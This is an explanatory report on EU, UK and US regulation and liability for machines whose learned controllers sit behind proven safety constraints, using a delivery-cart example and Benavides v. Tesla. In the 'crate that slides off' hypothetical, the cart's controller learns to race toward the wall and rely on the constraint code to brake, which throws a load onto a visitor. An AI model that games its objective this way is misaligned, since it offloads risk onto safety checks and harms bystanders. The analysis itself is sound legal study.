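Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess the six categories listed in Part A of Annex I, according to the European Parliament's summary. Two of these categories involve machine learning. Point 5 covers separately sold safety components whose behaviour is at least partly self-evolving and that rely on "machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Point 6 covers machines with such systems built in, but the independent body assesses only those systems.

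Whether a learned controller behind a conventional constraint belongs in these categories depends on what ensures the safety function. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. On the cart, the braking rule performs this function by stopping the cart before the wall, whatever the learned controller outputs. The controller only delivers loads. The braking rule is ordinary code, and the regulation's recitals (its introductory explanations) exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes programmed functions. The cart therefore seems to fall outside both points.

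That conclusion holds only if no learned component belongs to the trusted part. A neural network that measures the distance to the wall or detects people on the track helps to ensure the safety function, as does a learned barrier function or a learned backup controller. So would the cart's main controller if the manufacturer relied on it to brake gently enough to keep loads from sliding off.

Where a robot works can also affect whether its software needs outside assessment. According to Mahler, autonomous mobile machines must either operate in a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. A hospital robot that carries supplies within a laboratory wing could rely on a zone, but one that drives through public corridors must detect patients and visitors. If it uses a neural network to detect them, that network may need outside assessment.

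Intertek's *When Machines Learn* (2025) says more broadly that manufacturers can often no longer self-assess machines with AI that "can influence safety functions". Intertek sells certification services, and its wording goes further than the law. A learned controller influences the braking rule by affecting how often the rule intervenes, but the controller does not ensure that the cart stops.

A company that sells the constraint code and its computer as a separate product may still face stricter rules, because Part B of Annex I lists "logic units to ensure safety functions". Manufacturers can assess Part B products without an outside body only if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU recognizes as a way to meet the law.

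### Does a frozen network evolve?

Most neural networks in machines stop learning once they are in use. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers these networks.

Intertek (2025) argues that they do, including controllers trained by reinforcement learning whose parameters no longer change. On this reading, the danger comes from behaviour that nobody programmed, and when the learning took place matters little. The recitals offer some support, since they justify outside assessment by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can have all four characteristics.

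The wording of the law suggests that not every trained network is "self-evolving", since the term would then add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The recitals also describe machines that can learn new actions, and they require the risk assessment to cover an intended evolution of behaviour during the product's lifecycle. The exemption for software "incapable of learning or evolving" appears to fit a frozen network, although one could object that nobody "programmed" such a network in the usual sense.

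The narrow reading seems closer to the text, but it would let a manufacturer avoid compulsory outside assessment of a people-detecting network just by freezing it, even though freezing doesn't make the network any easier to inspect.

The European Commission's official guide may clarify the question, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group approved the official guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026. These did not include the text on AI-based safety functions, because the editorial group had not yet fully agreed on it. IBF Solutions also reports that four industry associations have asked for points 5 and 6 to apply later.

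A conventional constraint makes the dispute less important for approval:

| Design of the cart | Outside assessment if the network keeps learning | Outside assessment if the network is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, with a conventional sensor and braking rule | No | No |
| The same, but a network detects people | Yes | Disputed |
| A learned barrier or backup controller | Yes | Disputed |
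| Learned controller alone, responsible for avoiding collisions | Yes | Disputed |

The answers in the first row concern only points 5 and 6. The dispute still affects the three requirements in Annex III, because they apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour even if machine learning does not ensure a safety function.

A manufacturer may also replace a frozen network with a retrained one after selling the machine. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) finds that robot-safety standards assume fixed behaviour and provide no clear way to recertify a machine that changes. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is "substantial" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protection. Whoever makes such a modification must repeat the conformity assessment.

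A proof that covers any controller helps here because retraining cannot increase the risk of the event the proof rules out, though it can still increase other risks. For example, if the cart's new controller brakes harder than the old one, more loads may slide off.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Mahler explains that an AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine or component requires outside assessment. The original plan was to apply the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation side by side, with overlapping rules on human oversight and record-keeping.

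The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, changed this. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They will cover matters such as risk management, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The main dates are now:

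- 27 July 2026: the Omnibus entered into force.
- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation applies.
- 2 December 2027: the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses such as biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, and the new requirements for machinery must apply by this date.

For about a year and a half, manufacturers may therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour without the additional AI requirements. During the negotiations, the German machinery association VDMA supported moving machinery out of the AI Act's main regime but warned that a "halfway solution" could create more confusion than it removed.

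The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component. An AI system now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The cart's controller might qualify for this exception because it automates deliveries. Without the braking rule, though, a fault in the controller could drive the cart into somebody. The amendment does not specify whether to judge the effect of a failure with the constraint in place. Doing so seems more sensible, because people encounter the controller only as part of the complete cart. Even if the controller did count as a safety component, it would be high-risk only if the requirement for outside assessment also applied.

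### Vehicles for fixed areas and routes

Cars have separate rules. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes this possible for fully automated vehicles in three uses:

- carrying passengers or goods in a predefined area
- driving a predefined route with fixed start and end points
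- parking by themselves in predefined parking facilities

Member states can still regulate traffic and have no duty to designate areas or routes, so an approved vehicle may have nowhere to drive. The manufacturer must describe the conditions for which it designed the system, including weather, time of day and geographical limits. A geofence can enforce only the geographical limits. The manufacturer must also explain how the vehicle stays safe when conditions would exceed any of the limits it describes.

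Under the safety test, a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk" if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Manufacturers must support their case with documentation, tests and an analysis of traffic scenarios that includes rare situations and component failures. They must also report safety data once the vehicles are in use. A proof that a car never leaves its route would be useful evidence, but it could not establish the overall risk, which also depends on the hazards along that route.

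The Commission's regulation also allows an operator in the vehicle, or a remote one if it is safe, to ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby after an emergency stop, at no more than 6 km/h. In the 2023 San Francisco crash, the Cruise car began to pull over by itself and reached 12 km/h. A 6 km/h limit would not have protected the woman underneath, but an operator who checked the cameras first might have left the car where it was.

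Driverless vehicles have been able to enter the EU market since 2022 through a scheme for small production series, according to Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the limit on numbers for automated valet parking from 24 March 2026. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems more broadly (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

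### Functional-safety standards and formal proof

Functional safety means that safety equipment works when people need it. The basic standard for electronic systems is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for cars. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) outlines the procedure. Developers identify situations that could injure people and assess how dangerous each is. For the most dangerous situations, they must use additional methods to avoid systematic errors, such as coding mistakes. For random faults, such as a broken sensor, they must show that the probability of failure stays below a set maximum.

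ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), applies functional safety to AI. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using AI to develop one, and using a non-AI safety function to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. A hard constraint on a learned controller falls into the last category. The report describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements.

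ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will set requirements, is in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's description of the project, Part 1 will cover the same three uses, and developers should apply it together with existing functional-safety standards. So the constraint code around a learned controller would still have to meet the ordinary standard for its type of machine. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3, which gives examples, was still a draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

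None of the rules described here requires a formal proof for constraint code. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for demanding safety functions but accepts other evidence. ASTM F3269, the drone standard, calls for thorough verification but not specifically a proof. Under the Machinery Regulation, even harmonised standards are voluntary. Its recitals allow other technical solutions if the manufacturer's documentation shows that they meet the safety requirements, and that documentation could include a proof.

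A proof is most useful against systematic errors, such as the fault in the skull-base surgery robot's boundary rule, which tests might never have revealed. But a proof cannot establish how often hardware breaks. Suppose the cart's risk assessment calls for performance level d on the scale used with ISO 10218. That level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the distance sensor fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and nothing detects the failure, the cart's failure rate is ten times the limit, even if the proof of the braking rule is flawless.

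## Does a proven constraint reduce liability to an injured person?

A proof can help a manufacturer defend a claim, but it rarely decides the case. It shows that a named event cannot happen under stated conditions, and a machine can injure somebody without that event happening. The court has to decide whether the manufacturer was careful enough, or whether the product was safe enough.

### Negligence and liability without fault

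Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. An injured person must generally show that the manufacturer owed them such care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

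Suppose wear has reduced the cart's braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s² while its code still contains the old figure. A yearly brake test costs $200, and without it there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an injury causing $500,000 in harm. The expected loss is $500 a year, more than the test costs, so a manufacturer that neither tests the brakes nor tells the owner to do so is negligent. The proof of the braking rule is not a defense, because it assumes the cart can still brake at 2 m/s².

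Under strict liability, which doesn't require fault, the manufacturer must pay if a defect in the product caused the harm, however careful the manufacturer was. Verification therefore helps the manufacturer only as evidence that the product was not defective.

### The new EU directive

EU countries have had strict product liability since a 1985 directive. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies first supply or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive continued only for products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in May 2026, corrected this.

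Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026) notes that member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* describes them as "racing" to do so. A directive does not normally give people rights against a private company until national law implements it. In a country that misses the deadline, somebody hurt by a new cart would therefore have to rely on the old national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. The injured person might also have a claim against the state for being late.

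Software now counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The company that trained the controller and the company that wrote the constraint code can therefore both be liable to the injured person, whatever they agreed between themselves. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for work. Contracts and national caps may not limit this compensation.

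### When is a product defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The recitals, printed in full in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), explain that the standard is what the public at large may expect. A specification that only engineers have read does not set that standard. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those in Article 7 bear on machines with hard constraints:

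- how the manufacturer presents the product
- reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the recitals includes lapses of concentration
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale
- the foreseeable effect of other products used with it
- mandatory safety requirements
- for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose

The way a company presents a proof can count against it. If it advertises a cart as "proven collision-free", the public has reason to expect that the cart will never collide with anything, and listing the proof's assumptions in the manual may not lower that expectation. According to recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

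Recital 33 gives a smoke alarm as an example of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage. Constraint code sold separately with the computer that runs it seems to belong in the same group. If the cart hits the wall, the failure counts against the code, but it is only one of several circumstances. The supplier would say the code's purpose is to prevent collisions when the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², while a claimant would leave out the braking condition. People do not expect a smoke alarm to fail on humid days, and a court may take a similar view of collision protection that fails on a wet track.

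Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that builds a product able to start acting in unexpected ways "should remain liable" when this injures someone. Reading the recital as still requiring the claimant to prove a defect fits the directive better than reading it as making the manufacturer liable for every such injury. Article 10 puts the burden of proving a defect on the claimant, and a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot create a rule. Even so, the recital prevents the manufacturer from excusing itself on the ground that the network learned the behaviour and nobody could have predicted it.

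The same recital also helps manufacturers that use hard constraints, but only for behaviour that the constraints cover. It refers to the legitimate expectation that a product's software is designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a constraint that holds for any controller is about the most direct way to meet that expectation.

Recital 40 covers learning that changes a product enough to count as a substantial modification. The law then treats the product as newly sold when it changes. The ten-year period after which claims normally expire restarts, and a cart sold in 2025 that changes substantially in 2027 could arguably come under the new directive. A proof that covers any controller makes such a modification less likely, at least for the event the proof rules out.

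### Proving the claim

The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This could be nearly impossible when a neural network is involved, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

First, once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. For the cart, that could include the safety property, the model's assumptions, the proof, and the log of the learned controller's commands and the constraint code's changes to them.

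The other is a set of presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that caused the injury. Recital 46 includes products without the logging that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm, as when a glass bottle explodes.

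If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but they are excessively difficult to prove for technical or scientific reasons. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works.

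Manufacturers may rebut any of these presumptions, and a proof can help them do so. Suppose a visitor says that the cart drove into her. The version of the braking rule for moving obstacles guarantees that the cart is stationary at the moment of any contact. This supports the manufacturer's account that she walked into a stationary cart, but the manufacturer also needs a log showing that the sensors and brakes worked as assumed, because the proof covers only the cart in the model.

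But if the cart hits the wall, a valid proof helps the claimant. The proof rules out a collision when all its conditions hold, so the collision shows that at least one failed. Most of the conditions concern parts of the manufacturer's own product, such as the distance sensor, the brakes and the computer. The manufacturer would have to point to a cause outside the product, such as oil on the track, and then explain why the public should not expect a cart to cope with oil.

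The log may be deleted before an injured person sues. Injured people have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for only one year. A manufacturer that intends to rely on a proof has good reason to keep the data longer.

### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence for defects in software it still controls, or for a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer controls software for as long as it can supply updates, and recital 50 applies the same principle to machine-learning algorithms. A manufacturer that can still update its cart therefore cannot argue that the dangerous behaviour emerged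 only after the sale.

Compliance with the law is a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. Having passed a conformity assessment is not enough.

Under the remaining defence, based on the state of knowledge, the manufacturer is not liable if objective scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes the time the product remained within the manufacturer's control. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular company knew.

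A company that has proved a property of its software may still be unable to use this defence, because an ordinary test may be enough to reveal a hazard that the proof does not cover. Formal methods also make more defects discoverable. For example, Kouskoulas and colleagues published the fault in the skull-base surgery robot's boundary rule in 2013. A company that used the same rule today could hardly argue that the fault was undiscoverable, even if it had never attempted a proof itself.

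The defence is also not available everywhere. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive. Member states may keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of product where the public interest justifies it.

### A crate that slides off

Suppose the cart keeps learning in a warehouse after its sale. Its controller learns to deliver faster by driving towards the wall at full speed and leaving the braking to the constraint code. On one run, the code brakes fully from 2 m/s and the cart stops short of the wall, as proved, but a crate slides off the front and breaks a visitor's foot.

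A crate slides when the cart brakes harder than μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between crate and platform and g is 9.8 m/s². With μ = 0.15, friction slows the crate at 1.47 m/s². From 2 m/s, the cart stops in 1.00 m and the crate in 1.36 m, so the crate slides 36 cm forward on the platform.

The visitor's lawyer could argue as follows:

- The public expects a delivery cart not to throw its load at bystanders, and a proof about walls has no bearing on that.
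- The Machinery Regulation forbids loads from falling or being ejected. The cart broke a mandatory requirement that protects against this very risk, so the court must presume a defect.
- The controller developed its habit of late braking after the sale, and under recital 32 the manufacturer remains answerable for that.
- A raised edge on the platform would have held the crate. Alternatively, the code could have planned for gentler braking at 1.2 m/s². At 2 m/s, the cart could then accelerate only with the wall at least 2.04 m away, instead of 1.31 m, and deliveries would take slightly longer.

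The manufacturer has answers to these points:

- The purpose of the constraint was to keep the cart off the wall, and it fulfilled that purpose.
- The manual told users to strap down their crates, and a warehouse worker had not done so.
- Full braking protects people in an emergency, and a cart that always braked gently would hit some of them.
- If a later model has a raised edge, that alone does not make the earlier one defective.

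The visitor should win. Forgetting a strap is a foreseeable lapse, and under Article 13 only the visitor's own fault, not the worker's omission, could reduce what the manufacturer owes the visitor. A raised edge would have kept the crate on the platform without weakening the brakes, which answers the manufacturer's best argument, the one about emergencies. The state-of-knowledge defence fails too, because anyone who knew school physics could have calculated the slide. The proof only spares both sides an argument about whether the constraint code malfunctioned.

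The manufacturer would be in a stronger position if the visitor had stepped onto the track half a metre in front of the cart, because at 2 m/s no controller could have avoided hitting her. She would have to argue that the cart should drive more slowly wherever people can step out. By the braking equations, the cart can stop within half a metre only if it is travelling at about 1.4 m/s or less. The proof does not establish whether the public is entitled to expect a cart that slow.

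The cart with worn brakes is an easier case for an injured person. Brakes predictably wear, and the original code made no allowance for it, so the manufacturer cannot plausibly say that the defect arose later.

### Design defects in the United States

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests Florida generally uses for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that omitting that design made the product not reasonably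 safe.

In the crate case, the raised edge would be the alternative design. The claimant would need an expert to testify that the edge would have held the crate, and the manufacturer could respond with evidence about the edge's cost or the new risks it would create, such as injuries to people lifting crates over it. The manufacturer does not have to choose the safest possible design.

An injured person can cite one manufacturer's proven constraint as the alternative design in a claim against a competitor that sells carts without one. The proof would help show that the constraint works. The competitor could reply that the constraint also stops the cart needlessly or makes it too slow to be useful.

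### Benavides v. Tesla

The absence of a hard constraint was a central issue in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

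The claimants argued that the car should have had a geofence. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on a two-lane county road like this one. The claimants cited General Motors, which already geofenced its Super Cruise system, and a 2017 recommendation by the National Transportation Safety Board that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. At the trial, their expert Mary Cummings testified that Tesla had not adopted the geofencing other manufacturers were using, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. The claimants also criticized how the car monitored the driver's attention and its failure to brake for the parked vehicle.

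The car's one software limit for non-highway roads kept Autopilot's cruise control to 45 mph, but McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator. The limit applied to the software and not to the driver, which is common in machines that a person and a controller operate together.

In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that more than 70 car models had driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 had a geofence. That car allowed hands-free driving on mapped roads, whereas Autopilot required hands on the wheel and used cameras to follow lane markings. Tesla also argued that McGee would have crashed anyway, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road.

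Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida had considered causation in June 2025, before the trial. The claimants' own experts conceded that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. But there was evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent, and that allowing it on unsuitable roads led them to rely on it where Tesla knew it was likely to fail. With better limits, McGee would probably have been paying more attention. She therefore left the design-defect claim to the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* treats the case as raising an old question of product law about how far companies must go to make their products foolproof.

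In August 2025 the jury awarded $243 million against Tesla. About $43 million was compensation, already reduced for McGee's share of the fault, and $200 million was punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes the verdict as a sign that the jury accepted the arguments about road limits and driver attention. The verdict does not establish that a car without a geofence is defective, because the jury heard several theories together and may have relied mainly on another.

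Judge Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the company in July 2026, arguing in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that Florida law does not require features that were not standard at the time and that such verdicts discourage new safety technology. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek. That would reduce the punitive damages to a little under $130 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*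 (2026).

A proven geofence would have given Tesla a good answer to the argument about unsuitable roads, but not to the complaints about driver attention or braking. The Chamber's worry that one safety feature will invite claims for more seems overstated for hard constraints, since the case against Autopilot rested largely on its tendency to make drivers careless. But a constraint could also make people careless. For example, workers who have seen a cart stop before the wall many times may start to stand closer to its path.

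### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the question of who pays an injured person from the question of who was at fault. It provides for three roles:

- The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally.
- The user-in-charge sits in a car that can drive itself but may hand control back. While the system is driving, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
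- A licensed operator takes on the remaining duties for journeys without a user-in-charge, such as dealing with breakdowns.

The injured person normally claims from the car's insurer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act amends, the insurer must pay if the insured car caused the accident while driving itself. The claimant does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

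If the car caused the accident, a proven constraint therefore does not affect whether the insurer must pay an injured pedestrian. It could matter in the insurer's later claim against the manufacturer, and before any accident, when the government decides whether to authorise the car. The government must base that decision on principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As with the EU's test for automated vehicles, proof of a single property cannot establish that a car meets this standard. The Act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, so a company that submitted a proof without stating its conditions would risk prosecution. In 2025 the government said it intended to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

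### Do constraints make harm more foreseeable?

In negligence, a manufacturer is generally liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. There are two views of how a hard constraint affects this.

On one view, a proven constraint makes harm more foreseeable because it leaves a written record of what could go wrong. To prove the braking rule, engineers have to write down that the track must be dry and the brakes must deliver 2 m/s². A claimant can use that document to show that the company knew what would happen on a wet track. If the log also shows that the constraint code overrode the learned controller 400 times in a month, the company knew, or should have known, that the controller kept heading for the wall. The claimants in *Benavides* used records in this way. Tesla's data showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months,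 and that he often got it back by shifting into park and then back into drive.

On the other view, the constraint removes the most predictable accidents and leaves only remote ones. Anyone could foresee that an unverified network might drive the cart into the wall. Once the constraint is in place, a collision requires the brakes, the sensor or some other condition that the engineers checked to fail, and a manufacturer is not negligent for failing to guard against every remote combination of failures.

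The first view is stronger for hazards that the proof lists as assumptions or exclusions, and the second is stronger for failures that careful checks would not have revealed. Neither view supports the argument that a learned controller's behaviour is too unpredictable for anyone to be responsible. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm, rather than the exact sequence of events, was foreseeable, and a heavy cart hitting someone is plainly foreseeable.

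The first view might tempt companies to write less down. That would be a poor strategy in the EU, where the state-of-knowledge defence does not depend on what the company itself knew, and failing to disclose evidence leads to a presumption of defect. It would also make it harder to mount a good defence in the United States, where engineers may have to explain years later why they chose one design over another.

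### What a proof is worth as evidence of care

A proof is good evidence that the company took care to prevent the event it covers. Another expert can check it, and it can rule out mistakes that no reasonable amount of testing would find. It is not evidence that the company chose the right property to prove, tested the brakes or trained the people who load the cart. A court that heard only about the proof would know little about the precautions that mattered in the crate case.

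Going beyond normal industry practice does not prove that a company took reasonable care either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few other tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can fail to take reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a claimant might one day argue that a company was careless because it did not verify its constraint code. That argument is more plausible for simple rules like the cart's, where a proof takes little work, than for a robot whose behaviour nobody yet knows how to model.

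In the United States, a proof may help a company most against punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the award in *Benavides*. Tesla cites Florida case law that allows punitive damages only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. A company that identified a deadly hazard, proved a constraint against it and monitored the proof's conditions would be hard to describe that way, even if it still had to compensate the victim. The proof would offer much less protection if the company had also advertised it without its conditions, or had ignored a log full of warnings.

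## How is liability divided among the makers of the parts?

An injured person can usually claim the full amount from one company, which then has to recover a share from the others. Suppose five firms worked on the cart. One trained the learned controller, one supplied the constraint module (the braking rule and the computer that runs it), one made the distance sensor, one made the brakes, and an integrator assembled and sold the cart. If the cart hits the wall, each firm has a reason to say another firm's part failed.

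### Written promises for each part

The firms can prepare for this dispute by writing down what each part guarantees and what it assumes. Engineers call such a document an assume-guarantee contract. For the cart, it might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | A clean lens | Readings within 2 cm of the true distance |
| Brakes | A dry track and a yearly service | A braking rate of at least 2 m/s² |
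| Constraint module | Accurate readings, a braking rate of at least 2 m/s² and a total delay of at most 0.1 seconds | The cart never touches the wall |
| Learned controller | Working sensors | A command at every control step |
| Complete cart (integrator) | An owner who follows the manual | For every assumption above, a part or a site condition that satisfies it |

After a collision, investigators can check each maker's promise. If the cart braked at only 1.5 m/s² on a dry track within a year of its last service, the brake maker broke its promise. If the readings and the brakes were fine but the module let the cart accelerate too close to the wall, the module's supplier broke its promise. The learned controller's developer promised nothing about the wall, so under these terms it is not responsible for the collision, whatever command the network output.

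Some failures break no supplier's promise:

- The brake maker guaranteed 2 m/s² for new brakes, but the constraint module assumed it for the life of the cart.
- The sensor takes 0.04 seconds, the module 0.03 and the brakes 0.05. Each is within its own limit, but the total is 0.12 seconds.
- Somebody spilled oil on the track.
- A crate slid off the cart, and no line of the contract mentions crates.

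The integrator is liable for the mismatched brakes and the delays because it promised that the parts would fit together, but nobody made a promise about the oil or the crate.

Firms can look for such gaps before an accident. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) suggest drawing a diagram of who is responsible for which task, then checking each task against words such as "missing", "misassigned", "duplicated", "overloaded" and "late". On the cart, checking for "missing" might reveal that nobody has the job of measuring the brakes.

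The contract needs a rule for sharing losses from the gaps that remain. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) proposes dividing the loss according to who could have prevented the harm, who could have anticipated the failure, and who knew about limitations that the others did not. With the mismatched brakes, most of the loss would fall on the brake maker, which knows how its brakes wear, and on the integrator, which could have asked the brake maker about wear.

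### Component makers under the EU directive

These contracts do not bind the injured person. Under Article 8 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of the finished product is liable for damage from a defective component that it built in or agreed to. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective. Components include software and digital services that the product needs to work. If an error in the constraint module causes the cart to hit a visitor, the visitor can therefore sue the integrator, the module's supplier or both.

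Article 12 makes firms that are liable for the same damage "jointly and severally" liable, which means the injured person can demand the whole sum from any of them. If the damage is €100,000 and the visitor sues only the integrator, the integrator pays €100,000. Article 14 then lets the integrator pursue the other liable firms for their shares. The directive leaves the size of each share to national law. If the module's supplier has gone bankrupt, the integrator may never recover that supplier's share, but the visitor still gets the full amount.

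The right of recourse has an exception for small software firms. If the supplier of a defective software component was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, the integrator can waive this right in their contract. Constraint code is short, so a small firm could well write it. An integrator that signs such a waiver bears the loss from defects in the code, so it should check the proof and its assumptions itself before signing.

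Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is due to that product's design or to the integrator's instructions. Suppose the integrator told the module's supplier to assume braking of 2 m/s² for the life of the cart, and the brakes wore down to 1.5 m/s². The supplier can point to the written assumption and say that its code did what the integrator ordered. Without a written record, this would be hard to prove. The article makes no exception for a supplier that knew the instruction was unrealistic, although under Shaik's criteria that knowledge would count against it when the firms divide the loss.

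The owner can also legally count as a manufacturer. If a company buys carts, replaces their learned controller without the integrator's consent and resells them, it may have made a substantial modification. If so, it is liable like a manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the modification did not affect.

The United States has no federal counterpart to these rules. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Self driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations*, the federal road safety regulator held a public meeting in March 2026 that produced no new guidance on allocating fault.

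### Repairing the parts one at a time

Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, propose a formula that manufacturers and suppliers could write into their contracts. It builds on but-for causation, the usual starting point in law, under which something caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The method has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the failure in a model in which every part behaves as it really did.
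2. Replace one part with its specification and see whether the failure disappears. If no single replacement is enough, try pairs, then groups of three. Keep only groups from which no part can be left out.
3. For each part in such a group, repair all the other parts in the group and measure how far the system is still inside the failure region. That distance is what repairing this last part achieves.
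4. Average the distances for each part over all the groups it belongs to, and scale the results so that the shares add up to 1.

Their main example is an emergency braking system with a speedometer, a radar and a control unit. The radar outputs the inverse of the distance, so its reading rises as the obstacle gets closer. The control unit should multiply the two readings and add 10. An output of 250 or more counts as a failure because the brakes cannot tolerate it. The true speed and inverse distance are both 10, in made-up units, but each sensor reads 10 too high and the control unit adds 10 too much.

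| Version | Speedometer | Radar | Output | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part as specified | 10 | 10 | 110 | No |
| Every part as built | 20 | 20 | 420 | Yes, by 170 |
| Speedometer repaired | 10 | 20 | 220 | No |
| Radar repaired | 20 | 10 | 220 | No |
| Control unit repaired | 20 | 20 | 410 | Yes, by 160 |

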